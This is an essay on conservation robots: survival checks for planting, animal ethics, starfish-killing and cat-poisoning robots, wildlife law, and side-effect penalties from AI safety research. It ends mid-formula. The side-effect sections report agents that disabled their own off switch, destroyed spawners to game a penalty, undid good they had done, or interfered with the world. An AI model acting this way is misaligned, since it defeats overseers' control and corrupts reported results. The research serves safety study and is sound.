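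A project can cheat by choosing a poor site for comparison, because a plantation looks better beside overgrazed land than beside healthy young forest. Even honest comparisons can mislead if the sites differed from the start. Banin and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of tropical forests worldwide, in which naturally regrowing forests had recovered better than actively restored ones. But in most cases the two kinds of forest were not side by side, and people may have planted on the land that was least able to recover alone. The project should therefore choose its comparison sites before planting, ideally with somebody independent making the choice.

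None of these measures is enough alone, but some can reveal failures that others miss. Introduced timber trees can raise canopy cover quickly, but they would do poorly in a comparison with the species of a native forest. A seeding project could use canopy cover as a cheap yearly check and pay most of the money only after a survey of plants and animals on the ground, several years later. The survey needs to assess animals separately, because the project could otherwise meet every tree target on land that the original wildlife has left.

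### What it costs to check

Checking survival means visiting trees. To estimate the share alive to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a surveyor needs a random sample of about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385 trees

if half of them are alive. This assumes that each tree lives or dies independently, but trees on the same site share their soil, their weeds and their fires. The surveyor has to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trees checked at each site and ρ is how alike their fates are, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 trees per site and a ρ of 0.25, roughly what Banin and colleagues found for the first year, the multiplier is 5.75. The sample grows to about 2,200 trees on 111 sites. Counting more trees at each site would help little, so most of the cost is travel.

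In the Philippines, some sites were a two-day trek away. Each field officer was responsible for an average of 443 to 736 hectares, depending on the year, and also trained the community groups. By September 2017, 23 officers had died on duty and 89 had been injured. Hiring them accounted for less than 5% of the money allotted to the programme up to 2018. The department withheld the last 10% of each payment until an outside evaluator had confirmed the results, but at the time of the audit no evaluator had finished the work.

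Drones could make these checks safer and cheaper. The environment department told the auditors it wanted drones to map slopes and land unfit for planting, but its technology plan didn't include buying any. Drones would struggle to see seedlings under tall grass, so they could replace only some of the visits, and low flights would disturb animals. The company that drops the seed would also have a conflict of interest if it counted the trees with its own software, because mistaking weeds for seedlings would increase its pay.

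Outsiders can check plantings from satellite images at much lower cost, but only if they know where the plots are. Coleman and colleagues had no list of plantations, so they recorded 1,250 by asking local people, and mapped and surveyed 430 in full. El Universal could locate only about half of the plots in Quintana Roo, and Lighthouse Reports (2025) filed a freedom of information request for the Philippine records. Robots have an advantage over planting crews here because a seeding drone can log where and when it released each capsule. Its operator could publish the map immediately so that other people could go and count the trees.

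## Which animals count, and who decides when interests conflict?

When planted trees cover a grassland, larks leave and woodland birds move in. The site may hold as many birds as before, and perhaps none has died. Whether the planting did any harm depends on what can be harmed, which might be individual birds, all living things, or populations and ecosystems, such as the larks as a group and the grassland. Philosophers have defended each answer, and each would give a robot a different objective.

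### Individuals, living things and wholes

Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that the boundary of moral concern is *sentience*, the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. Some people with severe cognitive impairments have mental abilities similar to those of many animals. Nearly everyone agrees that these people's suffering matters for their own sake, so it would be inconsistent to ignore similar suffering in an animal only because of its species. Coghlan and Parker call this the argument from species overlap in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (2023) and note that opponents have found it hard to undermine.

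Ecologists often object that this view ignores rarity. It gives equal weight to the equal suffering of a rabbit and a bilby (a rare Australian marsupial), even if the bilby is one of the last of its kind. Singer's defenders can reply that rarity matters indirectly, because losing a species harms other sentient animals that depend on it. This reply is weaker for an obscure species on which little depends.

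Tom Regan also gave moral standing to individual animals, but he based it on rights. A robot built on Singer's theory could hurt a few animals to spare many others. Regan thought the total benefit to others could not justify violating an individual's rights.

In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor extended moral standing to every living thing. A tree feels nothing, but it grows, repairs damage and reproduces, so events can be good or bad for it, and Taylor saw no neutral reason to rank a person's good above a tree's. He argued that a machine's purposes come from its makers, while an organism's are its own. This was his answer to the objection that rust is bad for a car, yet nobody wrongs a car by letting it rust. He also accepted that people cannot live without killing, and proposed principles for resolving conflicts, such as choosing the course that does the least wrong. A ground robot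 could cross a meadow under these principles, but its designers would need a good enough reason to crush the plants and insects in its path.

The third answer goes back to the American forester Aldo Leopold, who in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) judged actions by whether they preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". The philosopher J. Baird Callicott developed this into a theory that species and ecosystems matter in themselves. The theory explains why extinction seems worse than the deaths of the last few animals. A species can even die out without anyone harming an individual, if too few of its members breed. Regan called the theory "environmental fascism" because it seemed to allow sacrificing any individual, human or animal, for the good of the whole. Callicott replied that duties to ecosystems add to older duties to family and humanity rather than cancelling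 them. Critics doubt that he found a satisfactory rule for deciding which duty takes priority.

In another, human-centred view, people should protect nature only because it benefits them. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser contrast this with views in which the environment has value in its own right. The human-centred view can justify protecting a reef that supports fishing and tourism, but it gives no reason for a robot to spare an animal whose death wouldn't affect people.

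### Fish, insects and starfish

Singer's boundary is hard to apply where the evidence of sentience is weak. The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, which a group of scientists signed in 2012, says that mammals, birds and octopuses have the necessary brain structures. Coghlan and Parker add that recent studies suggest fish and crustaceans can feel pain, and that researchers are still debating whether insects can.

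The experiments look for behaviour that a reflex would not easily explain. Lynne Sneddon and colleagues (2003) injected the lips of rainbow trout with bee venom or acid, and the fish took longer to resume feeding. Some of those given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel. Sceptics such as the neuroscientist Brian Key reply that fish lack the cortex that produces pain in humans. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) found that bumblebees avoided uncomfortably hot feeders less when the feeders held sweeter sugar water, which suggests that they weigh heat against food. There is much less evidence about starfish, which have a ring of nerve tissue and a cord along each arm instead of a brain.

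The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed in 2017 that animal protection law should cover a whole order of animals, such as all beetles, once sound experiments find one credible indicator of sentience in one species of that order, without waiting for certainty. One worry is that this would bring a huge number of animals under protection. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch requires only precautions in proportion to the risk, and wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge what is proportionate. Under this approach, a manufacturer might have to raise a mower's blades slightly to protect beetles, but weak evidence that beetles are sentient would not justify a ban on mowing.

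Another approach is to multiply the probability that an animal is sentient by the harm it would suffer if it is. Suppose a designer gives beetles a 1% chance of sentience and assumes that a sentient beetle's death is a hundredth as bad as a hedgehog's. Killing 10,000 beetles is then as bad as killing one hedgehog. Both inputs are guesses, but they would largely determine the result for a machine that kills thousands of insects.

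### A robot that kills starfish

COTSbot and its successor, RangerBot, are built to kill an animal, the crown-of-thorns starfish. QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* reports that they detect it with 99.4% accuracy. The early detector was only about 65% accurate, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, partly because some corals are spiky too.

A single accuracy figure does not show how many injections would go into something other than a starfish. Suppose the robot examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are starfish, and misjudges 0.6% of the starfish and 0.6% of everything else. It would find about 99 starfish and mistake about 59 other objects for them, so more than a third of its targets would be wrong. This share grows as starfish become rarer.

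The main safeguard is human checking. Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* reports that people approved every injection in the first trials, and that researchers still monitored the robot when it later worked autonomously. According to Digital Trends, a robot unsure of its target can send a picture to a person. QUT states that the bile salts leave no residual effects on the environment, but this doesn't show how they would affect another animal injected by mistake. In QUT's undated account, human divers still kill the starfish, and the robots are meant to take on the same task.

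Cosmos attributes around 40% of the reef's total decline in coral cover to the starfish. The species is native to the reef, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef* notes, although QUT's title calls it invasive. QUT blames nutrient runoff from the land for accelerating the outbreaks since the 1960s. Someone who values the ecosystem therefore has a reason to end outbreaks and reduce runoff, but not to eliminate the starfish. The number of starfish killed would be a poor measure of success because it is easiest to raise where an outbreak continues.

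### A trap that poisons cats

The Felixer is a solar-powered box placed beside a track or fence in Australia to target feral cats. It is stationary, but it detects, selects and sprays animals without a human operator. When its software classifies a passing animal as a cat or fox, the device squirts the animal's flank with gel containing 8 milligrams of the poison 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate). The cat swallows the poison when it grooms.

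Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024), in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, tested up to nine of these traps at a time for 30 months in Sturt National Park, a desert area of New South Wales. The traps recorded 17,425 events and fired at only 11 things that were neither cats nor foxes: nine kangaroos, a bilby and a tumbleweed. The team calculated a specificity of 99.93%.

That average includes thousands of easy cases, such as passing vehicles, small rodents and blowing debris. The risk to particular species can be much higher. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, ran an older model without poison, mostly in Tasmania, to see which animals it would have shot.

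| Animal | Trial | Passes | Classified as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feral cat | Pedler and colleagues | 1,144 | 25.5% |
| Red kangaroo | Pedler and colleagues | 1,191 | 0.7% |
| Greater bilby | Pedler and colleagues | 164 | 0.6% (one animal) |
| Tasmanian devil | Rickards and colleagues | 528 | 23.1% |
| Common wombat | Rickards and colleagues | 25 | 12% |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | Rickards and colleagues | 45 | 6.7% |
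| Spotted-tailed quoll | Rickards and colleagues | 507 | 0.2% (one animal) |

The quolls weigh about as much as cats but can be told apart by their shorter legs and bounding gait. Devils, an endangered species, walk much like cats.

A misfire is not always fatal, because many Australian animals tolerate 1080. To estimate the danger, divide the dose in a cartridge by the dose per kilogram that kills half the animals:

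body weight at which one cartridge has an even chance of killing = 8 mg ÷ lethal dose per kg

With Rickards and colleagues' doses, this gives 1.9 kilograms for a devil, 5.3 for a wombat and about 28 for an eastern grey kangaroo, if the animal swallows all the gel. Young devils and wombats and many grey kangaroos would be at risk. By contrast, Pedler and colleagues estimate that a 25-kilogram red kangaroo would have to swallow ten cartridges.

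Newer Felixers add a camera and image-recognition software to the laser sensors. Reardon-Smith (2025) explains in *The bush turkey among the cats* that earlier models had fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs when people used them outside the desert. The camera model made no such mistakes in 601 trap-nights in Sturt National Park. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the older models misfired only 11 times in 4,723 trap-nights. At that rate, they would average 1.4 misfires in 601 trap-nights and have about a one-in-four chance of none.

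*Feral cat management tool*, an Australian guide for land managers, sets out safeguards:

- The trap must first run for at least two weeks taking photographs only.
- Nobody may load poison if it has wrongly identified more than 0.5% of other species as targets.
- Where dingoes are protected, the trap may not use poison during their whelping season.
- Only trained and authorised people may handle the cartridges.
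- Pet owners can fit a Bluetooth tag that deactivates the trap.

Whether a trap meets the 0.5% limit can depend on which animals managers count together. In its less cautious laser setting, the trap in Sturt National Park fired at 2.25% of passing kangaroos. It would fail the test if managers judged kangaroos separately, but might pass if they pooled them with thousands of mice. Local preparation can also take longer than two weeks. Reardon-Smith reports that rangers generally spend several months training the software at each new site.

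The cautious setting fired at 0.41% of kangaroos, but it also fired at only 20% to 23% of cats, compared with 40% to 44% for the less cautious setting and the camera model. Any cat the trap doesn't fire at may go on to kill bilbies, so a limit that protects native animals from the trap leaves them more exposed to cats.

The Felixer is now in use, although access varies by state. The national regulator approved it around the start of 2023. In New South Wales, the EPA's *Pesticide Control 1080 Felixer Cartridge Order 2022* had already set conditions for its cartridges. Victoria has since allowed it by permit on specified public land (Dempster, *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria*). In Western Australia, government scientists are still analysing a larger trial that ran across 2025 and 2026.

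### Conservationists and their critics

In *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats*, Page argues for killing them. A feral cat in the bush kills about two animals a day, and cat predation was a significant factor in 27 of 47 extinctions of Australian reptiles, birds and mammals. Page runs a conservation organisation that supports the Western Australian trial. Page wants managers to remove cats humanely and without endangering populations of other species.

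Advocates of *compassionate conservation* reject such killing. Arian Wallach, Marc Bekoff and colleagues (2018) set out four principles: first do no harm, value individual animals, give moral consideration to animals whether or not they are native, and seek peaceful coexistence. On this view, the fact that people brought cats to Australia does not make a cat's life worth less. Matt Hayward and colleagues (2019) answered that following "do no harm" does not prevent harm, because native animals suffer and die when introduced predators are not killed. Compassionate conservationists reply that managers should address underlying causes and use methods such as building fences or protecting dingoes, which may keep cat numbers down. How well dingoes do this is disputed.

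Part of the disagreement is about facts. Pedler and colleagues recorded 19 camera detections of cats per 100 nights where the traps operated, compared with 46 in a neighbouring area. But they studied only one area with traps and one without, and cats could move between them. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* reports that 20 traps killed nearly two-thirds of the cats in a fenced paddock in six weeks. Cat numbers are still only a proxy for how many native animals survive. Page acknowledges that neighbouring cats or foxes may move in after a resident cat dies, and Reardon-Smith describes the benefits as ambiguous where control does not greatly reduce cat numbers.

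The method of killing also matters. In a parliamentary question recorded in Parliament of Victoria's *1080 poison* (2023), the state politician Georgie Purcell called the Felixer cruel and said its poison kills slowly and painfully. Pedler and colleagues obtained usable times for four collared cats, which stopped moving 1.5 to 7 hours after the trap fired. These times support her claim that the poison is slow, but the trial did not measure pain. Even a faster, painless poison would not satisfy everyone. Coghlan and Parker explain that some philosophers think death itself does not harm an animal that has no desires about its future, while others consider the loss of that future a severe harm.

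### "Harm no animal" is not "protect the reef"

These disputes correspond to objectives that an engineer could write down. Three candidates for a reef or desert robot are:

- **Harm no animal:** minimise the number of animals the robot itself kills or injures.
- **Reduce harm to animals:** minimise the number killed or injured by any cause, including other animals.
- **Protect the place:** maximise living coral, or the chance that native species survive.

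A robot with the first objective would score highest by staying on the boat. If it patrolled the reef anyway, it would swim past every starfish, because the coral they later ate would not affect its score.

The second objective would make the Felixer fire. If a cat that kills two animals a day would have lived another year, killing it prevents up to 730 other deaths. The number is lower if another cat takes its place or some of the prey would soon have died anyway. But quolls are also predators, so the same reasoning could justify killing native quolls, which few people on either side of the dispute would accept.

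The third objective justifies injecting starfish during an outbreak, but a robot rewarded only for coral cover would also have an incentive to kill the butterflyfish that eat coral. These fish are more plausibly sentient than starfish or coral, whose polyps are very simple animals.

People have to choose a robot's objective before anyone can judge its performance, because better detection does not determine which objective is right. A perfect starfish detector would help a robot either spare starfish or kill them.

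### Sorting the harms

Coghlan and Parker adapt a scheme by the animal welfare scientist David Fraser to classify the ways AI can harm animals. They include only harms to individual animals.

1. **Intentional and condemned or illegal.** Poachers have tried to hack tracking data that conservationists collected to protect animals, including Bengal tigers in India.
2. **Intentional but accepted or legal.** Their main example is AI that lets farmers confine livestock more closely. The Felixer would also belong here.
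3. **Unintentional and direct.** A self-driving car hits a small animal because nobody programmed it to avoid one. A mower that cuts a hedgehog is similar.
4. **Unintentional and indirect.** Manufacturing and powering the machines destroys habitat, or farmers who rely on software stop watching their animals and neglect them.
5. **Foregone benefits.** Nobody builds or pays for a system that would have helped animals.

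The fifth category includes harm from inaction, so it could cover native animals that die because nobody installs a trap. Coghlan and Parker don't treat every harm as a wrong, and people can use their list without agreeing on how much animals matter. Designers can use it to notice harms, but not to weigh a poisoned cat against the bilbies it would have eaten. The list covers only harms to individual animals, so designers would need a separate check for species decline.

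### Letting the owner decide

Oliver Bendel, a Swiss specialist in machine ethics, offers a much simpler procedure for a robot vacuum cleaner in *LADYBIRD* (2017). It is a decision tree, a series of questions whose answers lead to an action. The robot checks whether something lies in its path, then whether it is an animal, and then how big it is. A cat is too big to suck up, so it needs no special protection. For a ladybird, the robot stops and, if necessary, alerts the user. To recognise one, it would combine colour, spot pattern and an image of the whole insect, because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

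Notes attached to the tree give the moral, economic or safety reason for each choice, so a buyer could read in the manual why the robot spares some animals and not others. Bendel considers the moral assumptions crude and does not expect everyone to share them. Some people want their vacuum cleaner to remove spiders, and manufacturers could sell them a different version. He argues that a robot in the home can simply do what its owner would do. In 2017 he proposed a student project to build a prototype.

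This works less well outdoors, where a robot's owner rarely owns the place or the animals. One diver may want the starfish on a reef killed and another may want them left alone, but a robot can't do both. The animals have no say unless someone appoints a human guardian to speak for them. In public places, therefore, much of the decision falls to lawmakers and regulators.

### What the law protects

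The US Marine Mammal Protection Act treats disturbance as harm. Its general definition of *harassment*, added in 1994, covers pursuit, torment or annoyance that could injure a marine mammal, or could disturb it by disrupting behaviour such as nursing, feeding or sheltering. A drone pilot who drives resting seals into the sea may therefore break the law even if no seal is hurt. Because the definition of disturbance depends on behaviour, a seal that lies still while its heart races might not count. For military readiness and federal research, the Act has a narrower definition, which counts disturbance only if the animals abandon or significantly alter their behaviour, or are likely to.

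European law considers both individual animals and populations. The Birds Directive forbids deliberately disturbing wild birds, especially while they breed, but only where the disturbance is significant for the directive's conservation aims, so frightening one gull would rarely qualify. The Habitats Directive forbids deliberately disturbing certain strictly protected animals, including bats, otters and whales. In a 2021 case about Swedish forestry, the EU's highest court ruled that this protection applies even if the activity has another purpose and poses no risk to the species' conservation status. A survey team therefore could not defend disturbing a bat roost simply by saying that bats are common or that it only wanted photographs.

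The EU's human-centred drone rules generally limit ordinary flights to 120 metres above the ground and require the pilot to keep the drone in sight, but they set no minimum distance from bird colonies. Countries may restrict flights in particular zones for environmental reasons, but Velilla and colleagues point out that this protects wildlife only indirectly, through protected areas. They contrast this with the United States, which bans drone flights over national parks and wildlife refuges. Local rules can protect animals more directly, as when German towns ban mowers at night.

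The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists environmental protection among its aims. Its definition of a *serious incident* includes serious harm to property or the environment, and providers of "high-risk" AI systems must report such incidents. But the high-risk categories mostly cover uses that affect people, such as hiring, policing and credit, and the safety of certain products. A wildlife drone would usually fall outside them. Even if a high-risk system killed an animal, its provider might not have to report it, because nothing in the Act classes one animal's death as serious harm to the environment.

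Permits can control a robot's behaviour much more precisely. Before Pedler and colleagues could test the Felixer trap, they needed approval from a university animal ethics committee, a state scientific licence, a permit from the pesticide regulator and a risk assessment by the parks service. The parks service required them to use the trap's most cautious algorithm setting for the first 24 months.

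Research rules also determine which animals a committee has to consider. The EU directive on research animals covers vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, and applies only to procedures that may cause at least as much pain or distress as a skilfully inserted needle. Many drone surveys probably fall below that threshold. Australia's research code also covers vertebrates and cephalopods, so an ethics committee applying it has to consider the cats that a Felixer targets but not the starfish that COTSbot targets.

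## How can a machine be penalised for side effects nobody listed?

An *impact measure* is a formula that scores how much an agent has changed the world, whatever the change is. The designer subtracts this score from the agent's reward. The penalty is meant to protect animals from harms that nobody foresaw, which laws and permits don't cover.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the general form:

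total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward for the agent's latest action, s is the resulting state, and the baseline s′ is the state to compare it with. The *deviation measure* d gives the difference between the two states as a number, and the weight β sets how heavily the agent is penalised for that difference.

The penalty is soft because some tasks require irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that breaks a vase on its shortest route with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. A hard constraint against irreversible changes would rule out both. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette. Similarly, it should let a planting robot dig the holes it needs while deterring it from digging through a badger's sett.

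The designer still has to choose the baseline and the deviation measure, and poor choices can create three bad incentives. *Interference* means the agent prevents changes it would not have caused. *Offsetting* means it completes its task and then undoes the benefit. *Insensitivity to magnitude* means the penalty is no larger for a large harm than for a small one.

### What to compare the world with

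The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the robot began work. This works if only the robot changes the world. Otherwise the robot is also penalised for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eaten sushi can't be restored, so the agent scores better if it takes the dish off the belt. In an ecosystem, where animals eat, grow and die all the time, a robot would have many such reasons to interfere.

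The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the robot had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot receives no penalty for letting it happen. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, where an agent earns a reward and then undoes what it did to avoid a penalty. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps receiving a penalty until it puts the vase back on the belt. A robot rewarded for freeing turtles from nets could similarly free a turtle and then put it back in the net.

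The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing at that step. An agent that rescues something is penalised for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue afterwards. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline because it doesn't penalise the same action repeatedly and never penalises inaction.

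A stepwise comparison can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it falls, it breaks in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add *inaction rollouts*. They simulate what would follow from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing more, then compare the two futures, giving nearer moments more weight. The designer needs a model that can predict those futures.

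Someone also has to define what "doing nothing" means for the robot. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) points out that for an agent driving a car, it means taking its hands off the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues add that the agent wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash caused by doing nothing would have spilled it anyway. For a drone in flight, doing nothing could mean hovering, landing or cutting the motors.

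A designer could also use people as the baseline for impact, comparing the changes a survey drone causes with those caused by the people on foot it replaces. This would adapt a proposal by Kosoy, cited in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), to judge an agent against one that always delegates to a human. Kosoy's proposal concerns how well the agent performs rather than what it changes.

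### How to measure the difference

One deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. The *reachability* of state y from state x is:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps from x to y when the agent follows policy π, and E is the average over many attempts. The discount γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant states count for less. If γ is exactly 1, R is the best available chance of ever reaching y. *Unreachability* is then:

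d = 1 − R(s; s′)

This measure gives any irreversible action the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an agent that must push a box aside to reach its goal. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. If the agent pushes the box to the right instead, it can push it back later, but it then ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the original state exactly. Both moves therefore get a penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter route.

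*Relative reachability* counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every possible state x. The "max" means that the agent pays for each state that has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline, and earns no credit for states that have become easier to reach. Jamming the box in the corner now costs more, because it rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

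*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the fact that designers get objectives wrong and correct them later. The correction comes too late if the robot has already broken something that the corrected objective requires. A robot that preserves its ability to pursue a range of other goals, even random ones, may also preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward for action a in state s as:

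total reward = r(s, a) − (λ ÷ n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The weight λ has the same role as β, and n is the number of auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the robot could score on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. Because ∅ means doing nothing, the formula includes the stepwise baseline.

The vertical bars mean that the robot is penalised for becoming more able to achieve a goal as well as less able. This can matter for safety. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their own off switch, while agents penalised for both gains and losses left it alone. But penalising gains also discourages the desirable changes that a restoration robot is meant to make.

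### A pool in the way

Suppose a planting robot has to get to the far side of a small pool. It can drive straight across, which permanently destroys the pool, or take a detour, which carries a 0.2-point penalty for time and battery charge. The robot can be in three positions (the near side, the far side or the detour), and the pool can be intact or destroyed, which makes six states.

While the pool is intact, the robot can reach all six states. After crossing, it can reach only the three in which the pool is destroyed. With γ equal to 1 and the stepwise baseline, the relative reachability penalty for crossing is therefore 3/6 = 0.5. The detour has no impact penalty because the robot can always drive back. Crossing lowers the robot's total reward by 0.5β and the detour lowers it by 0.2, so the robot goes round once β exceeds 0.4, even though the designer never specified that pools matter.

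A second pool farther along, with its own 0.2-point detour, reveals a weakness. Destroying one pool rules out half of all the states. Destroying the other rules out half of those that remain, which is only another quarter of the total. With β at 0.5, a value that would save a single pool, the costs are:

| Route | Detours | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round both pools | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
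| Destroy one, go round the other | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Destroy both | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The robot does best by destroying both pools. The designer would need a β above 0.53 to save two pools and slightly above 2 to save ten. Under relative reachability, the penalty grows with the amount of damage, but each further loss of the same kind adds less to it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight in the sum, which could help, but somebody would then have to decide which states matter.

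The example also works only because the robot's state, its description of the world, includes the pool. In Jiao and colleagues' grassland fleet, an impact measure could make up for a reward that omits nests, but only if the state includes them.

A more detailed state makes exact relative reachability harder to compute. Twenty pools, each intact or destroyed, have about a million possible combinations, and the exact calculation compares every pair of states, about a trillion in all. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't practical beyond very small worlds, and suggest using a sample of representative states.

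### Results in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure in *gridworlds*, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, with 20 repeats. The table shows which designs produced each bad incentive.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Interference | Offsetting | Insensitivity to magnitude |
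|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | No | No | Yes |
| Unreachability | Inaction | No | If discounted | Yes |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | No | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility | Starting state | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility | Inaction | No | In most versions | No |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | No | No | No |

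When the baseline is the starting state, the unreachability penalty avoids interference only by accident. The moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

A badly designed penalty can be worse than none. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test, while agents with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline scored 0. But in the box test, the agent with no penalty scored 0, while agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored close to 1.

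These scores show what each design can do when its weight, β, is well chosen. The researchers tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what they really wanted, which the agent couldn't see. A designer who can't list the harms in advance has no such measure for choosing β.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test agents in larger worlds that change by themselves. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells, then heads for an exit.

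Green cells don't affect the agent's reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley consider it cheating to mention green cells in the training penalty, because the agent is supposed to avoid damage that nobody pointed out.

One simple approach penalised agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels with "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random, the agents learned to destroy the spawners to stop them changing the board. In a task where the agent only had to find the exit, even a mild penalty almost completely stopped it from reaching the exit, without making it any safer.

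Turner and colleagues then tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. They used a single auxiliary goal, which software generated from the agent's random exploration without any information about which cells mattered. They compared this agent with one trained the same way but without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Similar |
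| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

The result with spawners is the most encouraging for attainable utility preservation, because the starting-state penalty usually earned no reward there. On two of the static tasks, however, the starting-state penalty prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation but earned less reward.

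Surprisingly, even one arbitrary goal helps. Turner and colleagues suggest this is because destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the loss. Using four or eight goals did not bring the further improvement they expected.

Several features of the experiment would be hard to reproduce on a nature reserve. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps before training on its task, and the method doesn't prevent serious mistakes during training, so a real robot would have to do most of its learning in a simulator. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. The penalty's weight had to be set carefully, because at high values the agent stopped moving entirely.

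### Rewarding what could still be done

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), the researchers derive the penalty from a simpler idea, which is that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent receives a bonus for leaving future tasks possible:

bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

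F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Vᵢ(s) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the sooner the agent could complete task i from state s. D is 1 when the current task ends and smaller before then. The researchers make every possible state an equally likely future goal. In the example with one pool, again without discounting, crossing would leave three of the six future tasks possible and the detour would leave all six, so the difference is 0.5β, as before.

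The bonus alone led the agent to take the sushi in every episode, because a future task might need it. Adding a baseline stopped this interference by giving the agent credit for a future task only to the extent that an agent that had done nothing could also have completed it. In a world without chance events, the bonus with this baseline produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

The exact version also caused no side effects in the vase and box tests, or in a puzzle with two coins to collect and two boxes. In that puzzle, an agent whose only bonus was for being able to return to its starting state jammed both boxes. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so after the first coin the agent could no longer earn the bonus, which therefore stopped discouraging side effects. With three boxes, the exact future-tasks calculation ran out of memory. A small neural network that estimated the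 values could handle the puzzle, but it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

A robot's designer could copy their way of choosing β. For the exact agents, they used the highest value at which the agent still earned its full task reward. Finding that value doesn't require knowing what the side effects are.

The 2020 paper also reverses the earlier preference for the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalises the agent for opening the door. But once the door is open, doing nothing means leaving it open, so the agent has no incentive to close it. Krakovna and colleagues now recommend comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted. A robot that opened a gate in a predator-proof fence would then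 have a reason to shut it.

But that baseline led to offsetting in most of the 2018 versions. Shutting the gate undoes harm the robot caused, while putting the turtle back in the net undoes good it did. Both actions bring the world closer to the baseline, so the baseline alone can't be used to reward the first and discourage the second.

### Setting the weight while the machine works

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed weight with one that changes with experience. Their method adapts attainable utility preservation. Instead of calculating what an agent could achieve on auxiliary goals, it uses scores from several overseers, such as small language models that each check for a different kind of problem. The system picks the action a with the highest value of:

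U(s, a) − λₜ × Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

U is the main agent's own score for the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious fallback action. After each step t, the weight changes:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η × (ℓₜ − α)

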